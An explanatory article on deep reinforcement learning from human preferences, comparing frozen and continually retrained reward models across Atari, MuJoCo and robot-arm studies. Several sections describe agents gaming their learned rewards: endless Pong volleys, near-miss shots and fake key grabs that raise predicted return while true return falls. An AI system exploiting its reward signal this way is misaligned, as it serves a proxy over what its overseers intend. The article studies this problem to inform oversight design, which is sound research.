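# Frozen and continually retrained reward models in deep reinforcement learning from human preferences

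## Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot body, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the reward. In deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, a neural network called the reward model replaces that rule. People watch pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and pick the better clip in each pair, and the reward model learns from their choices to predict the reward.

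The people can make all their comparisons at once, after which the reward model stays fixed, or continue making them while the agent learns, so that the reward model keeps changing. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, partly because they have frozen reward models at different points and drawn conclusions about freezing in general.

The state is the agent's situation at one moment, such as the joint positions and speeds of a simulated robot or, roughly, the last four screen images in an Atari game. The agent's policy maps each state to probabilities over the actions it can choose. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one run of the game or task. Training algorithms usually discount later rewards a little, so they maximise $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ with $\gamma$ just below 1. Because the policy determines where the agent goes, each policy has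 its own state distribution, meaning how often it visits each state. In Breakout, for example, a beginner loses a lot of balls and sees an almost full wall of bricks, while a good player sees walls with holes in them that the beginner never reaches.

When the reward comes from a model, there are two returns. The true return is the sum of the real task's rewards, and the predicted return is the sum of the reward model's outputs. The agent optimizes only the predicted return.

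Learning a reward from comparisons is useful because, for many tasks, the right behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to put into a formula. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the example of a simulated one-legged robot doing a backflip. A person taught it with about 900 answers in under an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, a product of backward rotation and a weighted sum of height, joint effort and backward sliding, but they judged the resulting flip much less elegant. Hand-written rewards can also fail in ways the score doesn't reveal. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) found that a simulated walker trained on a standard benchmark's own reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. They got it to use both legs with 200 human comparisons.

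People can't practically score all of the agent's behaviour, because the backflip alone took about 70 hours of simulated experience and Atari games take thousands. A reward model trained on a small number of human judgments can score all of it. The judgments are comparisons rather than marks out of ten because people compare clips far more consistently than they score them, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. On the robot tasks, where the size of the reward varies a lot, comparisons were also easier to learn from than scores, even when a program supplied exact scores. On Atari, neither format was consistently better.

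### The training loop

Most later work builds on the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, who tried it on Atari games and on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. It has four parts:

1. The agent acts in the environment under its current policy.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, out of the resulting behaviour. A person marks one clip as better, or calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.
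3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.
4. The agent trains on the reward model's predictions with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and the new behaviour supplies new clips.

The hired labellers took three to five seconds on average to make each comparison, and labelling for a whole run took between 30 minutes and five hours. The clips covered less than 1% of what the agent did.

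"So far" in step 3 needs qualifying. In the Atari runs, Christiano and colleagues kept only the latest 3,000 labels so that new ones would carry enough weight after the agent's behaviour had changed. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) kept every label. It also alternated between training the agent and training the reward model, which the 2017 system did simultaneously. In each of 500 rounds, the agent took 100,000 steps with the reward model held fixed, and then the reward model trained. When real people did the labelling, new labels arrived about every twelve rounds. So a "continually retrained" reward model in these papers is one that is repeatedly held fixed for a while and then updated. It differs from a frozen one in that someone returns to judge the agent's new behaviour.

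(A reward model is not strictly necessary. *SP3O* (2026) uses preferences between clips to estimate differences in return and updates the policy from those directly, which leaves nothing to freeze.)

### From choices to numbers

The reward model has to output a reward for each step, and the labels only record which clip won. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into scores. Write $\hat r$ for the reward model's output and $\hat R_i$ for the sum of its outputs over clip $i$. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

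$$\hat P[1 \succ 2] = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R_1 - \hat R_2)}}.$$

If the predicted rewards sum to 3 over the first clip and 2 over the second, the gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$ that the person prefers the first clip. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

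Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit the recorded answers. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left( \mu_1 \log \hat P[1 \succ 2] + \mu_2 \log \hat P[2 \succ 1] \right),$$

where the sum runs over all labelled pairs and $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is $(1,0)$ if the person chose the first clip, $(0,1)$ if the second, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie. In the example, a person who picks the first clip adds $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss. A person who picks the second adds about 1.31, and training responds by lowering the first clip's predicted sum relative to the second's.

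People misclick even when one clip is obviously better, so both teams assumed that one answer in ten is random. Ibarz and colleagues write the corrected probability as $0.9\hat P + 0.05$, which only changes 0.73 to 0.71. The correction matters much more when the sums differ by 10. The plain formula then gives the worse clip a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a single misclick adds 10 to the loss. With the correction, every choice has a probability of at least 0.05, so a misclick adds at most about 3.

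The formula uses only the difference between two sums, which limits what the model can learn from the labels. Adding the same constant to every step's reward changes nothing when the clips are equally long. Both teams also treated the overall scale as arbitrary and rescaled the outputs. The labels convey the size of a difference only indirectly. A clip worth 10 gets the same label against a clip worth 11 as against one worth 100, and, as Ibarz and colleagues point out, the model can learn to tell 11 from 100 only if the data happen to include comparisons with clips in between. A network that reads raw screen images could also easily memorise a few thousand labels. Both teams held back part of the labels to check for this, and Christiano and colleagues averaged several reward models trained on different samples of the data.

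### Three ways to freeze a reward model

A frozen reward model gets no further labels or updates while an agent trains on it. The outcome depends on how the reward model was trained before the freeze and on which agent trains on it afterwards.

In one of several stripped-down versions of their method, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training. The clips showed an agent that had barely begun to learn, so the experiment tested whether judgments about clumsy behaviour carry over to skilled behaviour. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) also uses only judgments gathered in advance, but they come from a ranked set of demonstrations of varying quality, so they are not limited to clumsy behaviour.

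Experimenters can freeze the reward model after it has gone through the whole training loop, including online labels, and then train a new agent on it from scratch. Ibarz and colleagues did this in Atari. The labels by then cover both skilled and clumsy play, so a failure cannot come from a lack of late labels. The experiment tests whether the reward model can train an agent other than the one it was trained alongside, since the new agent may visit states the first agent never did. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a standard check called the relearning test, which trains a randomly initialised agent on the frozen reward model and scores that agent by the true reward.

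In the design where labelling stops partway through training, the same agent goes on learning from the fixed reward model. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses this design and marks the last label with a dashed line on its learning curves. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) also uses it, because human raters eventually leave. Volunteers rated an agent live for five or ten minutes, a program converted the ratings into comparisons between moments a few seconds apart, and training continued without the volunteers. Of the three designs, this is the least demanding on the reward model, because the agent starts its unsupervised stretch from behaviour that somebody has recently judged. The question is how far that behaviour can change before those judgments stop applying.

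A result from one design does not transfer to another, because a reward model could fail to train a new agent and still work well for its original agent for another million steps.

A second confusion is that papers use "relabelling" for two unrelated operations. Online labelling collects new judgments on the agent's current behaviour. Replay relabelling updates the rewards attached to past experience, without any new judgments. Many algorithms store that experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly, so the stored rewards go out of date when the reward model changes. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues recompute all of them after every update of the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues get the same effect by storing no rewards and computing them whenever the agent draws on the buffer. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), where a language model makes the comparisons,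 also recomputes every stored reward. Lee and colleagues found that recomputing helped a four-legged robot learn to walk considerably better. This supports keeping stored rewards consistent with a changing reward model, but it isn't evidence that new labels help. With a frozen model, recomputing would leave the rewards unchanged.

### Synthetic labellers

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that used a synthetic labeller instead of people. This is a program that looks up the true reward of both clips and prefers the one with more, or answers with a tie when they are equal. It replies at once and costs nothing, so researchers can repeat a run many times. It also makes failures easier to explain, because people can give mistaken answers or want something other than what the game rewards. Ibarz and colleagues note that with a synthetic labeller, a bad result can only mean that the reward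 model fitted the labels badly or that the agent did badly at maximising the reward model's output.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) called perfect answers unrealistic and introduced a set of flawed synthetic labellers. One flips 10% of its answers, and another samples its answers from the Bradley–Terry probabilities. Others give more weight to the end of a clip, skip pairs in which neither clip shows anything good, or declare near-equal clips tied.

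Exploitation, or reward hacking, is behaviour that raises the predicted return while the true return stays low or falls. The method is meant for tasks without a known true reward, but studying it on a task that has one makes exploitation measurable. An experimenter can hide the game's score from the agent, then plot the true and predicted returns to see whether they diverge. Someone with only the reward model would see the predicted return rise and have no reason to worry. The backflip has no known true reward, so the experimenter can only judge the behaviour by watching a video.

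*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the gap between predicted and true reward for action $a$ in state $s$ as $\Delta(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) - R^*(s,a)$, then averages the size of $\Delta$ over the states and actions that the current policy visits. The scale of a learned reward is arbitrary, so the subtraction makes sense only after rescaling. Because the average covers only what the policy visits, a huge error in a part of the game where the agent never goes does no harm. If the policy changes and the agent starts going there, the same frozen model becomes a bad one.

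### Hiding the score and the end of the game

None of this works if the agent or the reward model can get the true reward from another source, and Atari games have two. One is the score on the screen. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examined reward models trained to predict the game's reward directly, without comparisons, and noted that in Seaquest such a model only has to detect a change in the score's pixels. When the score was removed, the model's output became much noisier. Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score area in all seven of their games, and in Enduro, a racing game, they also covered the speedometer.

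Ending the episode when the player dies can also teach the agent to stay alive, without any input from labellers. According to *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), a reward of +1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough for a high score in Breakout. An agent could therefore do well even if its reward model had learned almost nothing. Researchers who learn rewards from fixed datasets face a similar problem, and *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) looks for tasks where an all-zero or constant reward does not already produce good behaviour. To keep episode endings from guiding the agent, Christiano and colleagues withheld the signals for lost lives and finished games, so that play looked to the agent like one endless episode. Their synthetic labeller counted a penalty where an episode would have ended (except in Pong), and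 the agent had to learn about that penalty through comparisons.

These precautions matter for the question of freezing. Without them, a reward model could read the score off the screen. It would then presumably stay accurate whoever was playing, and freezing it would look safe. But the precautions also change the games. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that must surface for air. The agents trained by Ibarz and colleagues never learned to surface, because the extra time spent shooting was worth more than the small penalty for the game ending. Low scores in Seaquest are therefore partly due to the set-up.

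### Three views

Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. concluded from their experiments that labelling has to continue while the agent learns, because an agent trained against a fixed reward model tends to exploit its errors. Work by Brown et al. suggests that one round of judgments can be enough if the judged behaviour is varied enough for the reward model to extrapolate from it. McKinney et al. argue that continued labelling can make the reward model accurate only around the current agent's behaviour, so an agent's good play does not prove that the model has captured the task.

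## The case for labelling throughout training

The argument for labelling throughout training is that an agent visits different states as it learns. A simulated robot twitches and topples over at the start of training, so the first clips show a labeller only different ways of falling. By training on comparisons of those clips, a reward model can learn that falling forwards is better than falling backwards, but not whether long strides are better than short ones, because none of the clips contains a stride. Once the robot walks, the reward model still assigns a reward to every stride, and that reward depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

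The distribution of states the agent visits keeps changing during training, which Christiano and colleagues call the nonstationarity of the occupancy distribution. Neural networks tend to be unreliable on inputs unlike their training data, but usually something outside the network changes the inputs. Here the reward model helps to change them, because the agent moves towards states that the model scores highly, including those it scores too highly.

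Online labelling gives people a chance to catch these mistakes. In the 2017 system, Christiano and colleagues drew the clips for comparison from the agent's latest behaviour. If the reward model overrates some odd new movement, the agent does more of it, and it turns up in more of the clips. Labellers prefer the other clip in each pair, the reward model lowers its score for the movement, and the agent no longer gains from it. With a frozen reward model, nobody looks at the new clips, so the score stays high.

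### Moving all the labels to the start

Christiano and colleagues tested this in an ablation study, in which researchers remove or change one component of a method at a time to see how much it contributes. Their "no online queries" version used labels collected only at the start of training. A synthetic labeller answered every query.

The MuJoCo robots learned with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which limits how far a single update can change the policy. Each run used 700 labels, and the published curves average five runs. The Atari agents learned with A2C (advantage actor-critic), which trains a second network to estimate future reward and reinforces actions that turn out better than estimated. Each Atari run used 5,500 labels and lasted 50 million timesteps, and the curves average three runs.

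The full method collected a quarter of its robot labels and 500 of its Atari labels on clips from a randomly initialised policy, and the rest during training. Both versions therefore learned from clumsy behaviour, but only the full method also learned from later behaviour.

Reward models trained only on labels collected at the start performed poorly, a result Christiano and colleagues single out as particularly interesting. They conclude that human feedback "in general" has to be interwoven with reinforcement learning, which is a broad conclusion to draw from three or five runs per task. They published the results as learning curves, without a table of final scores, and Pong is the only task they name when discussing this result.

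A shortage of labels probably doesn't explain the failures. The appendix describes an Atari condition called "pretraining", presumably this one, that had 5,000 labels instead of 5,500. But 3,300 labels collected throughout training were enough for a Pong agent to match, or nearly match, an agent trained on the game's real score. At least in the runs that failed, 5,000 labels of a beginner's Pong were less useful than 3,300 labels collected as the agent improved.

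The other ablations help to show how important the result is. The full method selects the clips on which its several reward models disagree most, in the hope that labels for these will be the most informative. On some tasks this did worse than picking clips at random. Hu and colleagues note that the careful selection schemes in later work also often beat random selection only marginally. Clip length mattered much more. Performance changed a lot when the synthetic labeller compared single frames of the robot tasks instead of clips, and Christiano and colleagues estimate that they would have needed significantly more comparisons of single frames to get the same results. They also tried using one reward model instead of several, and removing a penalty on large network weights, but they draw no conclusions from either in their discussion.

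Clips picked at random during training still come from the agent's recent play. If people label clips only at the start, even a perfect selection rule could not find a skilled rally, because the agent has not yet played one. Showing the labeller the agent's current level of play seems to matter more than showing the most informative moments.

### Endless volleys in Pong

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles, and a player scores when the ball gets past the other's paddle. When humans gave labels only at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It then played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

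Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. They don't analyse which part it missed or why, but clips from an untrained agent suggest an answer. An agent that presses buttons at random loses nearly every point, so many of its 1.7-second clips show the ball passing its paddle. The synthetic labeller ranks those below clips in which nothing happens. Clips of a won point are rare, so the reward model gets a lot of evidence that missing the ball is bad and very little that getting it past the opponent is good.

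Suppose the reward model ends up giving −1 for a lost point and 0 for everything else, including a won point. An endless volley then has a predicted return of 0. Winning the point also earns 0, but a new serve follows. If the agent loses the next point with probability $p$, and otherwise volleys forever, its predicted return is

$$0 - \gamma^k p < 0,$$

where $k$ is the number of steps until the loss and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. So the agent does best by never finishing the first point. Under the real reward, the same choice is worth $1 - \gamma^k p$, which is positive, and the agent should go for the win. An agent that volleys forever has therefore optimized its reward successfully. Nothing in the game interrupts it either, since a game of Pong ends only when one side reaches 21.

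Such a volley has a true return of 0, compared with −21 for a player who loses every point and +21 for one who wins every point. On a chart of average scores, the agent would look like a player who wins about half the time. Only the video shows that it has learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. Further training on the same reward model wouldn't help, because a more skilful agent would volley more reliably.

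With online labelling, the gap would probably close without anyone having to diagnose it. An agent that can return the ball will sometimes win a point by accident, when the opponent misses. Clips of those points, which were missing from the initial labels, enter the pool. The labeller prefers them to clips of uneventful volleying, and the reward model learns to reward scoring.

### Loopholes found after the labelling ends

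In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose using learned reward models to make agents do what their users intend, eventually on tasks much harder than games. They make a general case for online feedback, citing the 2017 ablation and the experiments of Ibarz and colleagues with frozen reward models in Atari. They expect online feedback to adapt the reward model to the states that the agent currently visits, and to let the user notice and correct attempts to exploit the model. If the agent finds a loophole after labelling stops, there is no further feedback to correct it, and the agent can keep using it.

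Designers would find it hard to identify the loopholes before they freeze the reward model because, as Leike and colleagues explain, loopholes and brilliant solutions are both unexpected ways to get a high reward. Their example of a brilliant solution is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. No human would have recommended the move, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour. A reward model that penalised everything unfamiliar would rule out such moves along with the exploits. People can often tell the two apart more easily after seeing the behaviour, and Leike and colleagues base their whole approach on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it.

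Leike and colleagues don't claim that online labelling is sufficient. A labeller can only correct something that the agent has already done. This does little harm in a simulator, but a robot might injure someone before anybody has labelled that behaviour as bad, and an assistant might send an email that it should never have written. They therefore also want reward models to be accurate on states that the agent has never visited. They suggest asking people about hypothetical situations, and training agents to search for weaknesses in the reward model so that people can label what the agents find.

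If those ideas worked well enough, they would weaken the case for labelling throughout training, because a reward model with no serious errors anywhere could safely be frozen. According to Leike and colleagues, whether a better reward model can prevent exploitation in practice is arguably one of the biggest open questions about the approach, and possibly its greatest weakness.

### Success classifiers on robots

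A small group of researchers has done the work so far. Jan Leike, for example, co-wrote the 2017 paper, the 2018 Atari paper and the 2018 argument. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, ran into the same problem with a different kind of learned reward, the success classifier. This neural network takes a state as input, often a camera image, and estimates the probability that the task is complete, for instance that a mug is on a coaster. The reward is the logarithm of that probability. Users train the classifier with pictures of success instead of comparisons between clips.

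A classifier needs examples of failure as well. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, compared two ways to get them. They trained the fixed classifier once, before training the agent, using failures from a random policy. In their own method, VICE, the classifier keeps training, and every state the current policy visits counts as a failure.

The classifier can be trained with every state the policy visits labelled as a failure, even though the agent will sometimes succeed. Real successes also appear among the user's examples, so the classifier can't confidently reject them. A state that the classifier mistakes for a success appears only among the failures, so its score falls as the agent visits it more.

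The simulated tasks were to steer a point through a maze, walk a four-legged "ant" to a goal, and push an object with a robot arm. The figures below are average final distances from the goal over five runs, so lower is better. Where there are two figures, they are for two versions of the agent's objective, being at the goal at every step and being there at least once.

| Task | Fixed classifier | Retrained classifier (VICE) | True success signal |
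|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.35, 0.37 | 0.20, 0.23 | 0.11, 0.11 |
| Ant | 2.71, 3.93 | 0.64, 0.62 | 1.61, 1.01 |
| Pusher | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.09, 0.11 | 0.17, 0.17 |

With a fixed classifier and the "at least once" objective, the ant finished farther from its goal, on average, than the 3 metres at which it started. In the maze, the difference between the two classifiers is small compared with the variation between runs, and Fu and colleagues judge that both do well.

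Some of VICE's advantage over the fixed classifier may come from better guidance rather than fewer exploits. The last column shows agents that received a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. That reward can't be wrong, yet on the ant and pusher tasks those agents did worse than the agents with the retrained classifier. An agent that never reaches the goal learns nothing from this reward about which way to go, while the retrained classifier's score can rise as the agent gets closer.

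VICE also uses no new human labels. The user supplies examples of success once, and a program adds examples of failure. So these results support updating the reward as the policy changes, but they don't show that people have to keep labelling.

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019), which shares some authors with VICE, returned to asking people for labels during training. A real robot arm learned from camera images to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and slot a book into a shelf. Users supplied 80 pictures of success for each task. In two of the four conditions, the robot also showed the user a state at regular intervals and asked whether it counted as a success. It asked 25 questions in about 90 minutes of pushing, 50 in four hours of draping and 75 in three hours of shelving. Each success rate was measured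 over ten trials.

| Reward | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Human answers during training | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Policy's own states as failures (VICE) | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second row is the closest of the four to online labelling. The robot visited thousands of states, and labelling 25 to 75 of them with a yes-or-no answer raised the success rate from 0% to 60% on the mug task and from 0% to 100% on the cloth task. The book task did not improve.

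Singh and colleagues needed so few answers because of how the robot chose its questions. It asked about the state with the highest predicted probability of success since its last question. They found that a common rule in machine learning, asking about the examples on which the classifier is least certain, worked poorly. Wrongly accepting a bad state is the more harmful error because the agent then seeks that state out, whereas wrongly rejecting a good state only gives the agent less reason to go there. The harmful errors are therefore among the states with the highest scores, and the agent finds them during training. Nobody could have asked about most of those states in advance, because nobody knew which ones the agent would find.

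The individual percentages may be unreliable because they appear to come from one trained policy per condition, tested ten times. In simulation, where Singh and colleagues trained each method five times, VICE without human answers solved a similar mug-pushing task in every run, although it scored 0% on the real robot. The top and bottom rows are more dependable because, in simulation, the fixed classifier also failed in most runs of opening a door and picking up a ball, and the combined method did best on both tasks. The true success signal failed in most runs of those tasks too, so a lack of guidance may again partly explain the fixed classifier's failures. The conditions with human answers also had more labels in total than the fixed classifier, so this is a less controlled test of timing than the 2017 ablation.

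### Early labels and narrow labels

The 2017 ablation was meant to vary only when the labels were collected, but it also changed what behaviour they covered. Labels collected at the start of training cover a poor policy that does only a few things. Christiano and colleagues didn't test the same number of comparisons collected in advance on behaviour ranging from clumsy to expert, which would have been just as early and far more varied. Their experiment shows that labels on a poor policy's behaviour are a bad basis for training an expert one, but it doesn't show that feedback can't be given in advance.

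Singh and colleagues allow that a fixed classifier can escape exploitation if its examples of failure cover the entire state space. They consider this too much to ask of a user, but their experiments do not show how much partial coverage would be enough.

Using a neural network as the reward model may also have made early labels look worse than they are. In the robot tasks, the true reward is at most a quadratic function of quantities such as position and velocity, and Christiano and colleagues remark that they could have learned the reward in a simpler way if they had cared only about these tasks. A quadratic formula with the right coefficients is correct in every state, so comparisons of a stumbling robot might have been enough to find it. They used a neural network because it can also learn rewards that have no simple formula, but such a network can fit a quadratic closely on a stumbling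 robot's states and still be wrong on a walking robot's. In Pong, the reward model has to work from screen images, so no comparably simple method is available.

The training algorithms also let the agents move far from the behaviour that the labels covered. TRPO limits the size of each update, but many small updates can add up to a very different policy. Penalising the agent for straying from the labelled behaviour might have kept the early labels useful for longer, though perhaps it would also have kept the agent clumsy.

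## Freezing a finished reward model in Atari

The labels in the 2017 experiment were both early and narrow, and either property could have caused the failures. Ibarz and colleagues ran a test that avoided both. They first trained agents in nine Atari games with online labelling, with a synthetic labeller answering 6,800 comparisons over the course of each run. They then took the reward model from the best run in each game, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps.

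The new agent, which had the finished reward model from its first step, did not do significantly better in any game than the agents trained with online labels, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Its task should have been easier, because the original agent started with a reward model trained on the first few hundred comparisons and had to adapt whenever the model changed.

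### Learning from an expert and a reward model

The agents learned with DQfD (deep Q-learning from demonstrations), which combines trial and error with recordings of an expert. A neural network estimates $Q(o,a)$, the discounted total reward the agent will collect after seeing screen images $o$ and taking action $a$. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one. The reward model provides the rewards used in these estimates.

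An expert game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each game. These recordings stay in the replay buffer permanently, and an extra term in the training loss pulls the agent towards the expert's choices. In a state where the expert took action $a_E$, the term is

$$J_E = \max_a \left[ Q(o,a) + m(a) \right] - Q(o,a_E),$$

where $m(a)$ is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for every other action. If the network values the expert's action at 2 and the best alternative at 1.5, the loss is $1.5 + 1 - 2 = 0.5$. It falls to zero only when the expert's action leads by at least 1.

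The agent first trains on the demonstrations alone. It then plays, and the clips for the first 500 comparisons come from this play. In one version of the method, a program adds 1,000 labels, each ranking a clip of the expert above a clip of the agent. The reward model trains on all of these comparisons. The agent then trains on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the reward model, and the main loop begins.

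Each 100,000-step round of that loop is about 1 hour 50 minutes of play at normal game speed, so the online agent never had much longer than that to find errors in one version of the reward model. The new agent trained against a single version for all 50 million steps, or about 930 hours of play.

Ibarz and colleagues don't say whether the new agent trained "from scratch" had demonstrations, but it almost certainly did. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without demonstrations made no progress, whereas the new agents' true return was high enough at some point to fall afterwards.

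### Scores by game

The table gives the average scores of the expert and of the agents trained with online and automatic labels. Ibarz and colleagues show the new agents' scores in a bar chart without printing the numbers, so the last column gives their conclusion instead.

| Game | Expert | Online labels | New agent on frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | Much worse than online |
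| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | Much worse than online |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | Much worse than online |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | Not significantly better |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | Not significantly better |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | Not significantly better |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | Not significantly better |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | Not significantly better |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | Not significantly better |

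Ibarz and colleagues also plot the true and predicted returns during training for three games. The predicted return keeps rising while the true return plummets. The agents were getting better at collecting the reward model's reward, which made them worse at the game.

The lack of improvement in the other six games suggests that a changing reward did not badly slow the agent down, since a fixed reward would otherwise have helped. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that training the agent and the reward model together is "not intrinsically problematic". That seems right, although a small benefit from a stable reward could have cancelled out a small loss from the agent exploiting the reward model's errors, and the final scores wouldn't show either effect.

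Picking the reward model from the best of three runs may be less generous than it sounds, because "best" refers to the agent's score, and the highest-scoring run doesn't necessarily have the most accurate reward model. An agent can score high by luck. In Breakout, for example, the score depends heavily on whether the agent discovers that it can tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball around behind it.

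In the 2017 experiment, a Pong reward model trained only on labels from the start of training could produce endless volleys. Ibarz and colleagues also froze a Pong reward model, but only after it was finished, and it is not among the three they report as failures. Their agents had demonstrations and used a different learning algorithm, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the trouble in Pong came more from what the early labels covered than from freezing the model.

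### Rewards for near misses

All three exploits are near misses. Their descriptions come from *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list that Victoria Krakovna introduced in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018). The entries link to videos of the agents and credit Jan Leike, one of the researchers who ran the experiment.

In Hero, the player flies through a mine and shoots the creatures in the way. The agent learned to fire shots that seemed about to hit a spider but barely missed, because the reward model rewarded them anyway. In Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer collects keys in an underground temple. The reward model rewarded the agent too early, for a movement that looked like the start of grabbing a key, and the agent made the movement without getting the key. In Private Eye, where a detective hunts for suspects, the agent collected rewards for actions that only looked like capturing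 a suspect.

Ibarz and colleagues attribute the exploits to imprecisely timed rewards. Their reward models matched the game's rewards less well over short intervals than over long ones, and they say an agent can exploit this in some games.

Timing errors arise naturally when a reward model learns from rewards summed over 25-step clips. Suppose a shot hits a spider at step 15, but the model gives the reward at step 12, while the shot is still on its way. Any clip that contains both steps has the same total as it would with perfect timing. There are 28 possible positions for a clip that contains at least one of the two steps, and in 22 of them it contains both. Only the other six could reveal the error, and only three of those include the reward without the hit.

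The reward model's input makes precise timing even harder. It consists of four greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, covering about a quarter of a second, with noise added during training to prevent memorisation. At this resolution, a shot that will hit a spider and one that will just miss it can look almost the same.

As long as the agent usually follows through, an early reward does little harm. The agent lines up the shot, receives the reward, and hits the spider a moment later. But a real success uses up the opportunity: the spider dies, the key disappears from the room. A near miss leaves the spider alive and the key in place, so the agent can try again. If the reward model gives 1 for each near miss and the agent can repeat it every 25 steps, the discounted total with the paper's $\gamma = 0.99$ is

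$$1 + 0.99^{25} + 0.99^{50} + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99^{25}} \approx 4.5.$$

Taking the key once earns 1, plus any later reward. If the next reward of the same size is 200 steps away, it adds only $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$. With these invented but plausible numbers, the agent does about four times better by never taking the key.

This also suggests why the other games held up better. In Enduro, points accumulate continuously at a rate that depends on the car's speed, so a reward that arrives a few steps early still goes to a car that is driving fast, and there is no single event to fake. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, by contrast, rewards are so rare that most pairs of clips contain none, and the labeller calls most comparisons a tie. This leaves few labels from which the reward model can learn exactly when a reward is due.

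The automatic labels may also have contributed. Each one marks the expert's clip as better than the agent's, whether or not the expert scores in it. A reward model could learn from these labels that approaching a key the way an expert does is good in itself. This is speculation, since Ibarz and colleagues didn't compare frozen models trained with and without automatic labels. However, the labels improved online performance in exactly the three games where the frozen models failed.

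The demonstrations did not prevent the exploits, even though they strongly influenced these agents. Rohin Shah noted in his Alignment Newsletter summary of the paper that the method tends to favour demonstrations over preferences when the two conflict. In other runs, Ibarz and colleagues gradually phased out the pressure to copy the expert's actions, and scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye dropped. But that pressure applies only in states that appear in the recordings, and these don't show what to do after repeatedly missing the key, because an expert who wants the key takes it.

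### A good fit to the old agent's play

Ibarz and colleagues measured the reward models' quality in two ways, but neither would have helped much in predicting which models would fail.

One check compared the true and predicted rewards over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps while a trained agent played. With synthetic labels, the two generally agreed well, especially over the longer stretches. Montezuma's Revenge counted as a success on this check, but its reward model later failed when frozen. Long stretches hide timing errors, because a reward predicted three steps early nearly always falls within the same 1,000 steps. The play also came from the agent that had trained alongside the reward model, so the check covered few of the near misses that a different agent might specialise in.

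The other measure was the training loss. A tie adds at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the loss however good the reward model is, so Ibarz and colleagues compared the loss with the lowest value that the mix of labels allowed. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it stayed close to that minimum, which is easy to achieve when almost nothing happens in most clips. In Enduro, the worst case, it was more than four times the minimum, because the synthetic labeller distinguishes between clips that differ by a single point and the reward model mostly doesn't. Judging by the loss, freezing the reward model would have seemed safe in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye and risky in Enduro, when the opposite was true.

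Later theory treats this as a general problem. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) show that a reward model with low error on its training data can still lead to a policy with large regret, meaning that its true return falls far short of the best achievable. They attribute this mismatch mainly to the shift in the state distribution during policy optimization.

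### Why 6,800 labels left the loopholes open

Ibarz and colleagues argue that online labelling can close such loopholes once the agent exploits them in a significant part of its play. They compare this to adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs designed to fool it, though here the agent finds those inputs by pursuing reward.

The correction works even if the labeller never labels a near miss as bad. Neither a near miss nor an uneventful clip scores points, so a synthetic labeller labels the pair a tie. If the reward model's predicted reward is 2 higher for the near miss, the tie adds about 1.13 to the loss instead of the minimum of 0.69, and training narrows the gap. Comparing a near miss with a real hit lowers the near miss's predicted reward further.

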